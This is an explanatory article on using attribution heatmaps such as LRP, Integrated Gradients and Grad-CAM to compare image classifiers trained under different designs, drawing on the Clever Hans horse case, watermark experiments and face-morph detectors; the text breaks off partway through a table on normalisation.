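# Comparing explanation heatmaps across training designs to infer what a classifier has learned

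## What heatmaps are and what comparing them is meant to show

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as "cat" and "dog". It receives a picture as a list of numbers, usually three for each pixel (the strength of red, green and blue), and computes a score for each category. The category with the highest score is its answer. Most classifiers are neural networks, in which the numbers pass through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the result on. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many thousands of labelled pictures until the scores fit the labels.

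A trained network can have millions of weights, and reading them one by one reveals almost nothing about which properties of a picture drive the network's output. A heatmap, or attribution map, gives each pixel or region of a single picture a score that estimates how much it mattered to that output. Software usually displays these scores as colours over the picture. An attribution method is the procedure that computes the map from a trained model and an input.

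Researchers use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not in the setting where the model has to work. A cue is any property of the input that a model could use, such as a watermark, a texture or a shape. To look for shortcuts, a researcher can train the same classifier several times on deliberately different data, make heatmaps of the same pictures with each version, and infer from the differences which cues each version learned. The versions differ in their training design, which is the choice of training data, labels, preprocessing and objective.

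### Five ways to compute a heatmap

Suppose a model gives the picture $x$ a score $f(x)$ for one category, and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. The simplest heatmap is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score would change if pixel $i$ changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. However, the gradient describes only how the score behaves very close to $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as $x$ goes from 1 to 2. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no importance, even though $x$ alone produced the whole change in output.

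Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the real picture, and multiplies the average by the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, gives $x$ an importance of 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) keeps this definition and treats the straight line as one of many paths, all of which preserve completeness.

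Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and works backwards. Each unit divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, write the rule as

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i} z_{ij}}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. If a unit holds relevance 1 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixel scores sum to $f(x)$, though some variants of the rule give up the exact sum for numerical stability. LRP and the gradient can disagree because they answer different questions. On a network that plays the video game Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP put relevance on the ball, while the gradient peaked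 beside it, where the ball would have had to be to change the output most.

Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the category's score with respect to each grid, averages it into a single weight $\alpha_k$, and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The result is then enlarged to the size of the picture, where it appears as a smooth patch of colour with no fine detail.

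Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals. The analyst covers a region with a plain box, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. Google PAIR's 2022 interactive essay *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* demonstrates two drawbacks. Each box requires another run of the model, and boxes much smaller than the cue can miss it. On a fine grid, the map of a model that relied on a watermark no longer highlighted the corner containing the watermark, because covering one small piece left the rest visible.

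### Clever Hans and the copyright tag

In 1904 a horse named Hans was famous in Germany for tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. A commission looked for tricks and found none. Pfungst's *Clever Hans*, published in German in 1907, reports the experiments that explained the performance. Hans gave the right answer 98% of the time when the questioner knew which numeral was on a card, but 8% of the time when nobody present knew. In tests with large blinders, he got 89% right when the questioner was in view and 2 out of 35 when the questioner was out of view. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the correct number.

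Pfungst then produced the cue on purpose. When a questioner asked Hans for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Another 26 tests of this kind gave similar results. Pfungst wrote that "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation", meaning that he controlled the cue to confirm what he had inferred from watching.

Machine-learning researchers use the name of the horse Clever Hans for models that give right answers for reasons that will not hold elsewhere, and their standard example also involves horses. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and feeds the summary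 to a linear model. They performed almost equally well on the category "horse", with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the right pictures first) of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

The LRP maps did not match. The network's map placed relevance on the horse, while the Fisher vector model's placed it on a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues later counted such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the picture as a horse. These edits concern individual pictures, and the evidence for the whole category comes from average heatmaps, which were bright in the same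 corner. Test scores could not have exposed the problem because the test pictures also carried the tag.

### Predictive, encoded and used

The case helps distinguish three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a feature predicts the label, which anyone can answer by counting examples in the data, without a model. In the 2007 photographs, the copyright tag predicts "horse". The second is whether a model encodes the feature in its internal activations, the numbers that its units pass on. The usual test is to train a second, simple classifier to read the feature from those numbers. The third is whether the model uses the feature to produce its output. The test is to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

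The answers can differ. The tag was predictive in the test photographs for both classifiers. The Fisher vector model used it, but the edited picture suggests that the neural network did not. The network may still have encoded the tag, because a network can encode lettering in its early layers without any effect on the score for "horse".

The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay on shortcut learning, has a cleaner example. In a toy data set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the top left or bottom right, so location and shape predicted the label equally well. A small network trained on these images scored well on new ones of the same kind. Its reliance on location became apparent only when the experimenters moved the shapes to other corners. Human observers preferred shape, but nothing in the training data favoured it.

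The same essay describes a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that had learned to identify almost perfectly which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan. This is evidence that the classifier encoded the hospital. Its accuracy also fell on scans from new hospitals, which is weaker evidence that it used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because new hospitals also differ in their patients and machines.

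### Why one heatmap settles little

A heatmap highlights regions of an image, and one region can contain several cues. Google PAIR trained a cat-or-dog classifier that relied on the animal's colour. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and bodies, as a person would hope, so a reader who trusted them would have approved a faulty model. It is even harder for a heatmap to show that a model is responding to a missing cue. When half of the cats in the training pictures had a watermark, the model often mistook cats without one for dogs, but very few of the heatmaps for those mistakes highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. Google PAIR add that some of these mistakes may have been ordinary errors unrelated to the watermark.

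There is also no independent record of what the correct map would be. When a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the model or with the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that told the two apart, so they turned to axioms. Axioms still leave room for choice. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole change in output to the first input. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, credits half to each input. Both sets of scores add up to the change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

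Looking at more maps by eye does not solve this problem. The neural network in the horse comparison had its own shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they went through its maps for all 20 categories and found only after a clustering algorithm had grouped the maps. For some aeroplane pictures, the maps showed relevance on the padding, the strips that preprocessing adds at the borders to make a picture square. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output.

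The main limitation of a single heatmap is that it has no reference point. If a watermark region holds a tenth of the total importance, we can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing what it would hold for a model that had no reason to use the watermark. A second model can supply that figure. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built such a pair of models. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, in every combination, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When the objects were removed, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A sound attribution method should therefore give the object region much more importance in the first network than in the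 second.

Grad-CAM showed the largest such contrast among the heatmap methods tested. Another test used a series of scene classifiers, trained with a dog in anywhere from one scene category to all ten. As the dog appeared in more categories, it became less informative, and Grad-CAM's scores for it fell. The dog's outline changed little in the heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method.

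### The comparative inference

Yang and Kim knew what their models used and were testing the attribution methods. Someone who compares training designs argues in the opposite direction, from the maps to the models, and the argument needs every one of these premises:

1. The models differ only in their training design. The researcher secures this when choosing the designs, by holding architecture, pretraining, number of pictures and training schedule fixed.
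2. The models see the same images. This belongs to the making of the maps, along with using one attribution method, with one set of options, throughout.
3. Their maps differ. The researcher establishes this by measuring the maps region by region, since impressions from a few examples are unreliable.
4. The difference exceeds chance. Two models with the same design but different random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the pictures, also yield somewhat different maps. Training several models per design shows how large that variation is.
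5. The maps track what the models use. Two steps test this: checking the method on designs where the cue is useless or absent, and intervening, which means changing the images to see whether the outputs follow.
6. So the training design changed what the models learned.

The famous horse comparison does not satisfy the first premise. The neural network learned from ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, before being adapted to the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector model learned only from the 2007 edition. The heatmaps also came from different variants of LRP. They support the claim that the two models relied on different things, but they do not establish why. Bach and colleagues credited the network's depth and its training on many categories at once. Lapuschkin and colleagues pointed to the pretraining and to the way the Fisher vector model divides the image into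 fixed areas. Depth alone does not seem to be enough to prevent reliance on the tag, since *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a deep network, trained on the 2007 photographs, whose heatmap for a horse picture also gave the tag high relevance. That result rests on a heatmap and was not confirmed with an edited picture.

The inference depends mostly on the premise that heatmaps track what a classifier uses, and comparing maps makes this premise somewhat easier to satisfy. If an attribution method exaggerates sharp edges by the same amount in every model, subtracting one map from another cancels the exaggeration, but not errors that vary with the model. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP can assign different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function, so LRP maps can differ even when the models' behaviour does not. The gradient and Integrated Gradients do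 not have this fault, because they depend only on the function. Even in the textbook horse example, whether maps track use has been in dispute since Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example with controlled watermarks in *Feature salience*.

Different heatmaps can be evidence that two training designs taught different things, but matching heatmaps do not show that they taught the same thing. A model that relies on the colour of an animal's face and a model that relies on its shape can produce heatmaps that highlight the same pixels.

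## Choosing the training designs to compare

A difference between heatmaps points to a single cause only if the training designs differ in a single respect. If one model was trained on watermarked photographs and another on unmarked photographs taken with a different camera, the cause could be the watermark or the camera. Computing time also matters when choosing designs, because each one needs several training runs.

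### Planting, balancing and leaving out a cue

The most direct comparison uses a cue that the researcher adds to the pictures. Clark and colleagues took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three data sets that differ in which pictures carry a translucent watermark. In the confounded design, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures carry it. In the balanced design, half of each class does, and in the clean design no picture does. All three designs use the same underlying photographs, and a picture used for training in one never appears in the test set of another.

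A rule that used only the watermark would be right 80% of the time in the confounded set but no better than chance in the balanced set. Both sets contain the same number of watermarks, so a difference between the models trained on them points to the watermark's value as a predictor. A difference between the confounded and clean models is harder to interpret, because the clean model was trained without watermarks and may not encode them. Comparing the balanced model with the clean one shows how much of that difference comes from exposure alone.

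Clark and colleagues also made test sets in which every picture has the watermark, so that they could measure every model's maps in the same region. These pictures are unfamiliar to the clean model, which makes its response a doubtful baseline, so the balanced model is the better reference.

These contrasts require the researcher to suspect a particular cue in advance, and an artificial watermark may be easier to learn than natural cues. Balancing a natural cue can also require discarding a lot of data. Suppose 800 of 1,000 dog pictures and 200 of 1,000 cat pictures already have a watermark. Balancing the set by discarding pictures leaves only 200 each of marked dogs, unmarked dogs, marked cats and unmarked cats, or 800 of the original 2,000 pictures. The researcher would then have to train the confounded model on 800 pictures too, so that the training sets don't also differ in size.

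A cue can still be useful when it appears equally often in each class. If the marked dogs were mostly outdoors and the marked cats mostly indoors, the watermark would still predict the class in combination with the background. Choosing the watermarked pictures at random, as Clark and colleagues did, prevents this except for chance imbalances.

### Grading a cue and removing a real feature

The designs can also vary how well a cue predicts the label. If a share $p$ of the dog pictures and $1-p$ of the cat pictures have the watermark, a rule that uses only the watermark is right with probability $p$. Classifiers can be trained with $p$ at 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1. If the importance of the watermark region rises steadily with $p$, the rise is unlikely to be an accident of training. Yang and Kim's scene classifiers formed a series of this kind, with a dog in anywhere from one to ten categories.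 A series requires many runs, since six values of $p$ with ten seeds each make sixty models.

Training designs can also vary in how visible the cue is. In an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), students shrink a planted white marker from 5 × 5 pixels to 2 × 2, or dim it to a faint grey. They then use the gap in accuracy between clean and marked pictures to check whether the model still relies on the marker, and they check whether Grad-CAM still highlights it. Both checks are necessary because a fainter marker can be harder for the model to learn and harder for the attribution method to display. If the accuracy gap remains but the marker fades from the heatmap, the heatmap is failing to show a cue the model still uses. If both fade, the model has probably stopped using the marker.

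Researchers usually use preprocessing to remove features that belong to the subject itself. Skull-stripping, for example, removes everything except the brain from a head scan, so a network trained on stripped scans can't use the skull. Comparing models trained with and without a feature can show what a model uses when the feature is missing, but not that the original model ignored it. Even if accuracy stays the same, the original model may have used the feature, because a model can use a feature when it is available and classify just as well without it.

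Preprocessing also tends to change more than the researcher intended. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) used two versions of a public set of 26,580 face photographs. One version only rotates each face until it is level. The other also moves the eyes, nose and mouth towards standard positions, which should remove differences in pose. However, the standard positions suit adults, and the alignment stretched many faces vertically. Some children under three who had been classified correctly in the rotated version were then placed at least one age group too high.

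The network GoogleNet, trained from scratch on aligned faces, assigned 54.3% of aligned test faces to the right age group but only 44.6% of rotated ones. When trained on rotated faces, it classified 53.3% of rotated faces and 46.4% of aligned ones correctly. If the two networks' heatmaps differed, the cause could be the pose variation that alignment removes or the facial distortion it adds. Testing each network on the other's test set is an easy way to check how much difference a preprocessing step makes.

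### Limiting where the evidence can lie

The contrasts above suit a researcher who suspects that a model relies on something it should ignore, but a model can also ignore evidence it should use. *Accurate and Robust Neural Networks for Security Related Applications* (Seibold, Samek and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in detectors of face morphs. A face morph blends two people's portraits so that a face recognition system accepts the image as either person, which could let them share one passport. Blending leaves small traces around the eyes, nose and mouth. If the traces around the eyes are enough to recognise nearly every morph in the training set, the network may not learn to use the others, and a forger who removed the traces around the eyes might evade detection.

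Seibold and colleagues collected about 1,900 portraits of different people and started from VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They restricted the kind of evidence the network could use by adding noisy or blurred copies of each picture. Morphing changes fine pixel statistics throughout a picture, and the noise and blur were meant to stop the network from relying on them. They restricted the location of the evidence with partial morphs, in which some regions (the left eye, right eye, nose or mouth) come from a morph and the rest from a genuine portrait.

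Their four designs mix these pictures in different proportions. The last column of the table follows from the mixes.

| Design | Genuine | Complete morphs | Partial morphs | Pictures in which a given region is forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50% | 50% | none | 50% |
| One region | 50% | 10% | 10% for each of the four regions | 20% |
| Complex morphs | 50% | 10% | 10% each with one, two, three and four forged regions | 35% |
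| Multiclass, first stage | 20% | none | 20% each with one, two, three and four forged regions | 50% |

In the first three designs, the network classifies the whole image as genuine or morphed, and one forged region is enough for an image to count as a morph. In the first stage of the multiclass design, the network has four outputs, one for each region. Seibold and colleagues then replaced the last layer with one that classifies the whole image, and trained it on the complex-morph mix. They also kept training the second-to-last layer, at a lower learning rate.

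Partial morphs should train the network to use the whole face, because a network that uses only the eyes will miss some of them. Suppose such a network detects every forged eye. Under the naive design, it catches every morph in training. Under the one-region design, it misses every morph with a forged nose or mouth, which together make up 40% of the morphs. The complex-morph design penalizes this network less, because most morphs with two or more forged regions include an eye. If all combinations are equally common, the eyes-only network still catches 87% of them. The multiclass design avoids this problem because it requires a separate prediction for the mouth, which a network that ignores the mouth can't make reliably.

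The restriction makes the two classes harder to separate, because partial morphs share most of their content with genuine portraits. The one-region design also shows the network fewer forged regions. The table below gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses morphs and rejects genuine pictures equally often. The other columns cover test pictures with a single forged region, where the first figure is the percentage that the network detected and the second is the share of LRP relevance that fell inside the forged region.

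| Design | Equal error rate | Left eye forged | Right eye forged | Nose forged | Mouth forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.1% | 25%, 0.84 | 21%, 0.91 | 14%, 0.47 | 13%, 0.35 |
| One region | 7.2% | 81%, 0.96 | 89%, 0.92 | 79%, 0.97 | 71%, 0.68 |
| Complex morphs | 6.1% | 78%, 0.98 | 74%, 0.92 | 73%, 0.92 | 54%, 0.53 |
| Multiclass | 2.8% | 86%, 0.00 | 93%, 0.00 | 90%, 0.19 | 79%, 0.13 |

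The naive and multiclass networks have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but they perform very differently on partial morphs. The naive network flagged 13% of the pictures with a forged mouth, not far above the 5% of genuine portraits it flagged by mistake. The multiclass network flagged 79% of the forged-mouth pictures and 8% of genuine portraits. It was also the most robust to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small, calculated changes meant to fool a network. When Seibold and colleagues shifted pixel intensities by up to 6 in this way, the multiclass network still classified about 91% of the altered morphs correctly.

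Seibold and colleagues calculated the relevance figures by running LRP backwards from the output for "morph". They used a rule in the later convolutional layers that handles activating and inhibiting contributions separately, with weights of 2 and −1, and spread relevance evenly in the first layers. Because some units are active for every face and always send relevance to the same places, they subtracted the average map to remove this constant background. They then dropped all negative values and calculated each region's share of the remaining relevance.

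For the first three designs, the maps fit the detection rates fairly well. When only the mouth was forged, the naive network's maps placed 35% of the relevance on the mouth and 61% on the two genuine eyes. Seibold and colleagues conclude that this network had learned the eyes well and the nose and mouth only weakly. The match is loose, though. When the left eye was forged, the maps placed 84% of the relevance on that eye, yet the network detected only a quarter of these pictures. This is probably because the naive training set never mixed forged and genuine regions in one face, so the network was never trained to weigh one against the other.

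In the multiclass network's maps, 98% of the relevance fell on the genuine right eye when the left eye was forged, and the reverse happened when the right eye was forged. Seibold and colleagues suggest that the network compares regions with each other. For example, one unit might respond with 1 to a normal left eye, another with 1 to a matching right eye, and a third might subtract the right value from the left. If a forgery lowers the right eye's value to 0.2, the third unit outputs 0.8, which indicates a morph. LRP traces this output back to the left eye, which made the positive contribution. The forged right eye raises the output only by reducing the value that is subtracted, so it receives no positive relevance. This explanation fits the maps, but Seibold and colleagues offer it as one possible structure and did not isolate such units in the network.

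In the 2020 journal version, Seibold, Samek and colleagues say LRP shows that the improved training forced the networks to use every region of the face. The detection rates are better evidence for this than the maps, because a network that flags 79% of pictures in which only the mouth is forged must be using the mouth, even if LRP assigns the relevance elsewhere. The relevance figures also have a sampling problem, because they include only pictures that a network classified as morphs or gave a probability of at least 0.1 of being one. The naive network missed most partial morphs, so its averages probably come from a smaller and different selection of pictures. The size of chance variation is also unknown, because there are results for only one network per design.

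The group later became more cautious about LRP. In *Focused LRP*, Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert (2021) write that LRP often gives high scores to parts of a morph that contain no artifacts, and that its scores can't be interpreted directly because the final layers of the network combine evidence in complicated ways. In one example, the left eye has visible artifacts but LRP places most of the relevance on the right eye. In another, the artifacts are around the nose but the relevance is on the eyes. The detector had wrongly accepted both pictures as genuine, so it may have made little use of the visible artifacts, as the LRP scores suggest. Their alternative starts the backward pass before the final layers, from 49 units that respond strongly to morphs, and they tested it by replacing highlighted pixels with genuine ones.

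So a change in where relevance falls between training designs can reflect a change in how the network combines regions. From the naive and multiclass maps alone, a reader could easily conclude that multiclass training had taught the network to ignore forged eyes, when it had made the network much better at detecting them.

### Changing the pretraining

Researchers pretrain most image classifiers on another task, using a larger set of images, and then fine-tune them on the task of interest. Varying the pretraining while keeping the final task fixed can show whether the earlier task influences which features the model uses. But pretraining is expensive, so researchers usually download pretrained weights, which differ in subject matter, number of images and length of training all at once.

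In an early comparison from the 2017 study of faces, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained GoogleNet from scratch to tell men from women. Its LRP maps highlighted isolated details: eyebrows and lips for women, and the nose, chin and uncovered ears for men. When they pretrained the network on ImageNet first, the maps highlighted larger parts of the face. They also compared two VGG-16 networks for predicting age. The maps from the network pretrained only on ImageNet included more background and clothing, while those from the network further pretrained on about 523,000 portraits labelled with age concentrated on the face.

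Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that suitable pretraining counteracts overfitting and leads to a "holistic perception" of the face. They showed only a few example heatmaps to support this and took no measurements from them. The models with better-looking heatmaps were also more accurate. On the combined training set, the age network pretrained on portraits reached 62.8% accuracy, against 56.5% for the one pretrained on ImageNet alone. The portrait-pretrained network had also seen half a million more faces, so its heatmaps may look better because it had more training on the same task.

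Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, tested how pre-training affects heatmaps on images where the relevant pixels were known. They added artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults and trained VGG-16 to distinguish round lesions from irregular ones. One version was pre-trained on ImageNet and the other on telling male from female brains in 24,924 scan slices. They fine-tuned each version to five depths, from the first block of layers to the whole network, with 15 seeds for each. A heatmap's score is the fraction of its $n$ highest-valued pixels that lie inside the lesions, where $n$ is the number of pixels the lesions cover.

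The ImageNet models were more accurate than those pretrained on brain scans, but their heatmaps were worse with every attribution method when only the first one or two blocks were fine-tuned, and with some methods at other depths. Across all models, heatmap scores rose with accuracy, which favoured the ImageNet models. When Oliveira and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, those pretrained on brain scans had consistently better heatmaps. They suspect that leftover representations of everyday objects, such as cats and dogs, interfere with methods that pass signals backwards through the network.

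More recent work has not shown that this holds generally. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared pretrained and scratch-trained versions of two networks on three data sets, using five attribution methods and two measures of how well a map matches an expert's outline. Of 60 tests, 30 showed a significant difference. The pretrained model scored higher in 15 of these, and the scratch-trained model scored as high or higher in the other 15. Most of the differences were small.

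That even split combines two networks with different results. One, pretrained on chest X-rays, failed to converge on two of the three data sets, so its results there are weak evidence about pretraining. For the other, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, 8 of the 12 significant differences favoured pretraining, including all four on photographs of pets, which resemble ImageNet pictures. This fits Oliveira and colleagues' finding that related pretraining helps. The X-ray network is a counterexample, because on X-rays of collapsed lungs, the one data set where it converged, all the significant differences favoured training from scratch. But every model's maps were poor on that data set. At best, about 3% of the top-ranked pixels lay inside the outlines, which cover 1.4% of the image on average.

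The pretraining task can also involve language. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compares image encoders tuned on captions with encoders tuned on category labels. The caption-tuned encoders gave slightly less importance to the background, whether their answers were right or wrong, which suggests that better accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. The paper calls the visible differences subtle and advises caution because heatmaps are not causal evidence.

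### What to hold fixed

Whichever training designs are compared, several other things can change the heatmaps and be mistaken for a difference in what the models learned. Architecture is the most obvious. Cedro and Chlebus trained a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-201 from scratch on the same chest X-rays of Covid patients, and both separated the classes almost perfectly. With Grad-CAM, 22% of the top-ranked pixels lay inside the infected area for the ResNet and 32% for the DenseNet. If the two networks had also come from different training designs, a reader would probably have attributed this gap to the designs. In the face study, Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed some networks' smoother heatmaps to smaller filters in the first layers. Someone unaware of this could take a smooth map as a sign that the network considers the face as a whole.

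The number of training pictures must match too. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that networks learned best from a combination of rotated and aligned faces, and argued that the variety made their features more robust, but the combined set was also twice as large. A fair test of variety would use a combined set with half its pictures from each version, so that the total stayed the same.

Differences in training schedule are easy to overlook, especially when comparing objectives (the quantities that training tries to minimise). *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) compares heatmaps from networks trained with ordinary classification and with contrastive learning, which pulls pictures of the same class together in the network's internal representation. On the small-image benchmark CIFAR10, both objectives use the same architecture, but the contrastive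 network trains for 500 passes through the data instead of 200, with batches twice as large and a learning rate five times as high. Different objectives may need different settings to work well, but any difference in the maps can then be attributed only to the objective and settings together. The paper's second benchmark is better controlled because only the optimiser changes along with the objective.

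A network's starting weights can also affect its heatmaps. *Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation* (2025) examines networks that outline structures in microscope images and receive neighbouring slices of tissue through the three channels meant for red, green and blue. After ImageNet pretraining, the heatmaps assigned very unequal importance to the channels. One measure of the imbalance was about 31, against 0.06 for a network pretrained on microscope images. Colour matters in photographs, and the pretrained weights carried the resulting imbalance over to grey slices, where a researcher might have mistaken it for evidence of which slice matters most. Changing the attribution method does not expose the mistake, since the ImageNet network had the largest imbalance with every method compared, including occlusion.

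Random seeds should come in pairs. For each seed, the researcher trains one model per design with the same starting weights and, as far as the data allow, the same order of pictures, and then subtracts one result from the other. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

so whatever the two runs share drops out. Suppose a region's share of importance has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each design. With unrelated seeds, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.07. If pairing produces a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.03. The correlation may be much lower in practice, because small changes in the data can send two training runs in different directions, but pairing adds no training runs.

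Accuracy is the hardest of these to control, because the researcher can't set it directly. To control for it, Oliveira and colleagues measured heatmaps only on the 2,371 test pictures that every model classified correctly, and they repeated the analysis with models of similar accuracy. Without the second step, the higher accuracy of the ImageNet models would have hidden part of the effect of pretraining.

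Matching models on accuracy has a weakness, because the training design affects accuracy. To match a strong design with a weak one, the researcher has to pick unusually poor models from the first or unusually good ones from the second, and those models are not typical of their design. A model that relies on a shortcut can also score well on test pictures that contain it, as the Fisher vector model did with the copyright tag. It is therefore safer to compare accuracy on balanced test pictures and to report the heatmap comparison both with and without matching.

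## Making comparable heatmaps and measuring how they differ

After training, the researcher runs one attribution method on every model and compares the maps. Attribution software has many settings, most of which change the map. If a setting varies between models, the maps can differ for reasons unrelated to training.

### Choosing an output and handling signs

An attribution method explains a single number, but a classifier produces several. A cat-or-dog network computes one score per class, called a logit, and a final step called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes LRP as starting from a logit that the researcher chooses. The researcher can use the logit for the class that each model predicts, or for the same class in every model.

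Explaining each model's own prediction makes sense when studying one model, but it can make comparisons between models misleading. Suppose two models both treat a watermark as evidence for "dog", but one classifies a watermarked picture as a dog and the other classifies it as a cat. The map for "dog" highlights the watermark, while the map for "cat" leaves it out or gives it negative scores. A reader could wrongly conclude that only one model uses the watermark. Explaining "dog" for both models avoids this error.

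A single logit can still mislead, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the watermark raises the "dog" and "cat" logits by 3 each, the probabilities stay the same, but a map for the "dog" logit highlights the watermark. With two classes, the researcher can explain the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit, $d$. Explaining the probability $p$ has a different drawback. The gradient of the probability is

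$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_i}$$

and the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an undecided model but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Two models whose $d$ responds equally to every pixel can therefore have maps that differ 25-fold in strength, just because one model is more confident.

Scores can also be negative, which means that a pixel lowered the output. Variants of LRP handle negative contributions differently. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe the αβ rule, which separates the two kinds:

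$$R_i = \sum_j \big(\alpha\, s^{+}_{ij} - \beta\, s^{-}_{ij}\big)\, R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $s^{+}_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s share of all the positive contributions to unit $j$, and $s^{-}_{ij}$ is its share of all the negative ones. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance, so the map has no negative scores. If a model has learned to associate watermarks with dogs, this kind of map for "cat" can't show that the watermark counted against "cat".

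Keeping both signs also lets large positive and negative scores cancel out. LRP and Integrated Gradients fix the sum of the scores, but for an output of 1, pixel scores of 1 and 0 add up correctly, and so do 101 and −100. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) therefore mentions the ratio between positive and negative scores as a further criterion for a good map.

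Clark and colleagues measured importance regardless of direction by taking the absolute value of every score and then averaging over the three colour channels. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) averages the scores within a region first and then takes the absolute value, so positive and negative scores cancel. A region whose four pixels score 3, −3, 1 and −1 has an importance of 2 by the first procedure and 0 by the second. Cancelling removes random noise, but it can also hide a cue that the model detects by contrast, with positive scores on one side of an edge and negative scores on the other. A comparison of training designs can use either procedure, as long as it uses the same one for every model.

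### Resolution, scale and test images

A heatmap's resolution limits which regions the researcher can tell apart. Many image networks reduce a picture of 224 × 224 pixels to a 7 × 7 grid in the last convolutional layer, so each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 32 × 32 pixels. A watermark 16 pixels high fills at most half the height of a cell, and much of the importance it causes will appear outside its outline. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its units respond to simpler patterns that are less specific to any one class. If models with different architectures have different grids, the researcher can average the finer maps down to the coarser grid before comparing them.

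In maps with a score for every pixel, the highest scores often fall on the edge of an object, where a tight outline can miss them, so Hinns and Martens widened every outline by two pixels.

Differences in scale are harder to deal with. LRP keeps the sum of the relevance scores the same from layer to layer, a rule that *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) calls relevance conservation. Doubling all the weights in a network's last layer would therefore double every logit and every LRP score without changing the class the network assigns to any picture. Because raw totals are not comparable between models, researchers usually normalise the maps by rescaling them to a common range or total.

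Normalising also has side effects. The table shows made-up scores for three equal-sized regions (background, animal and watermark) in two models.

| Scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
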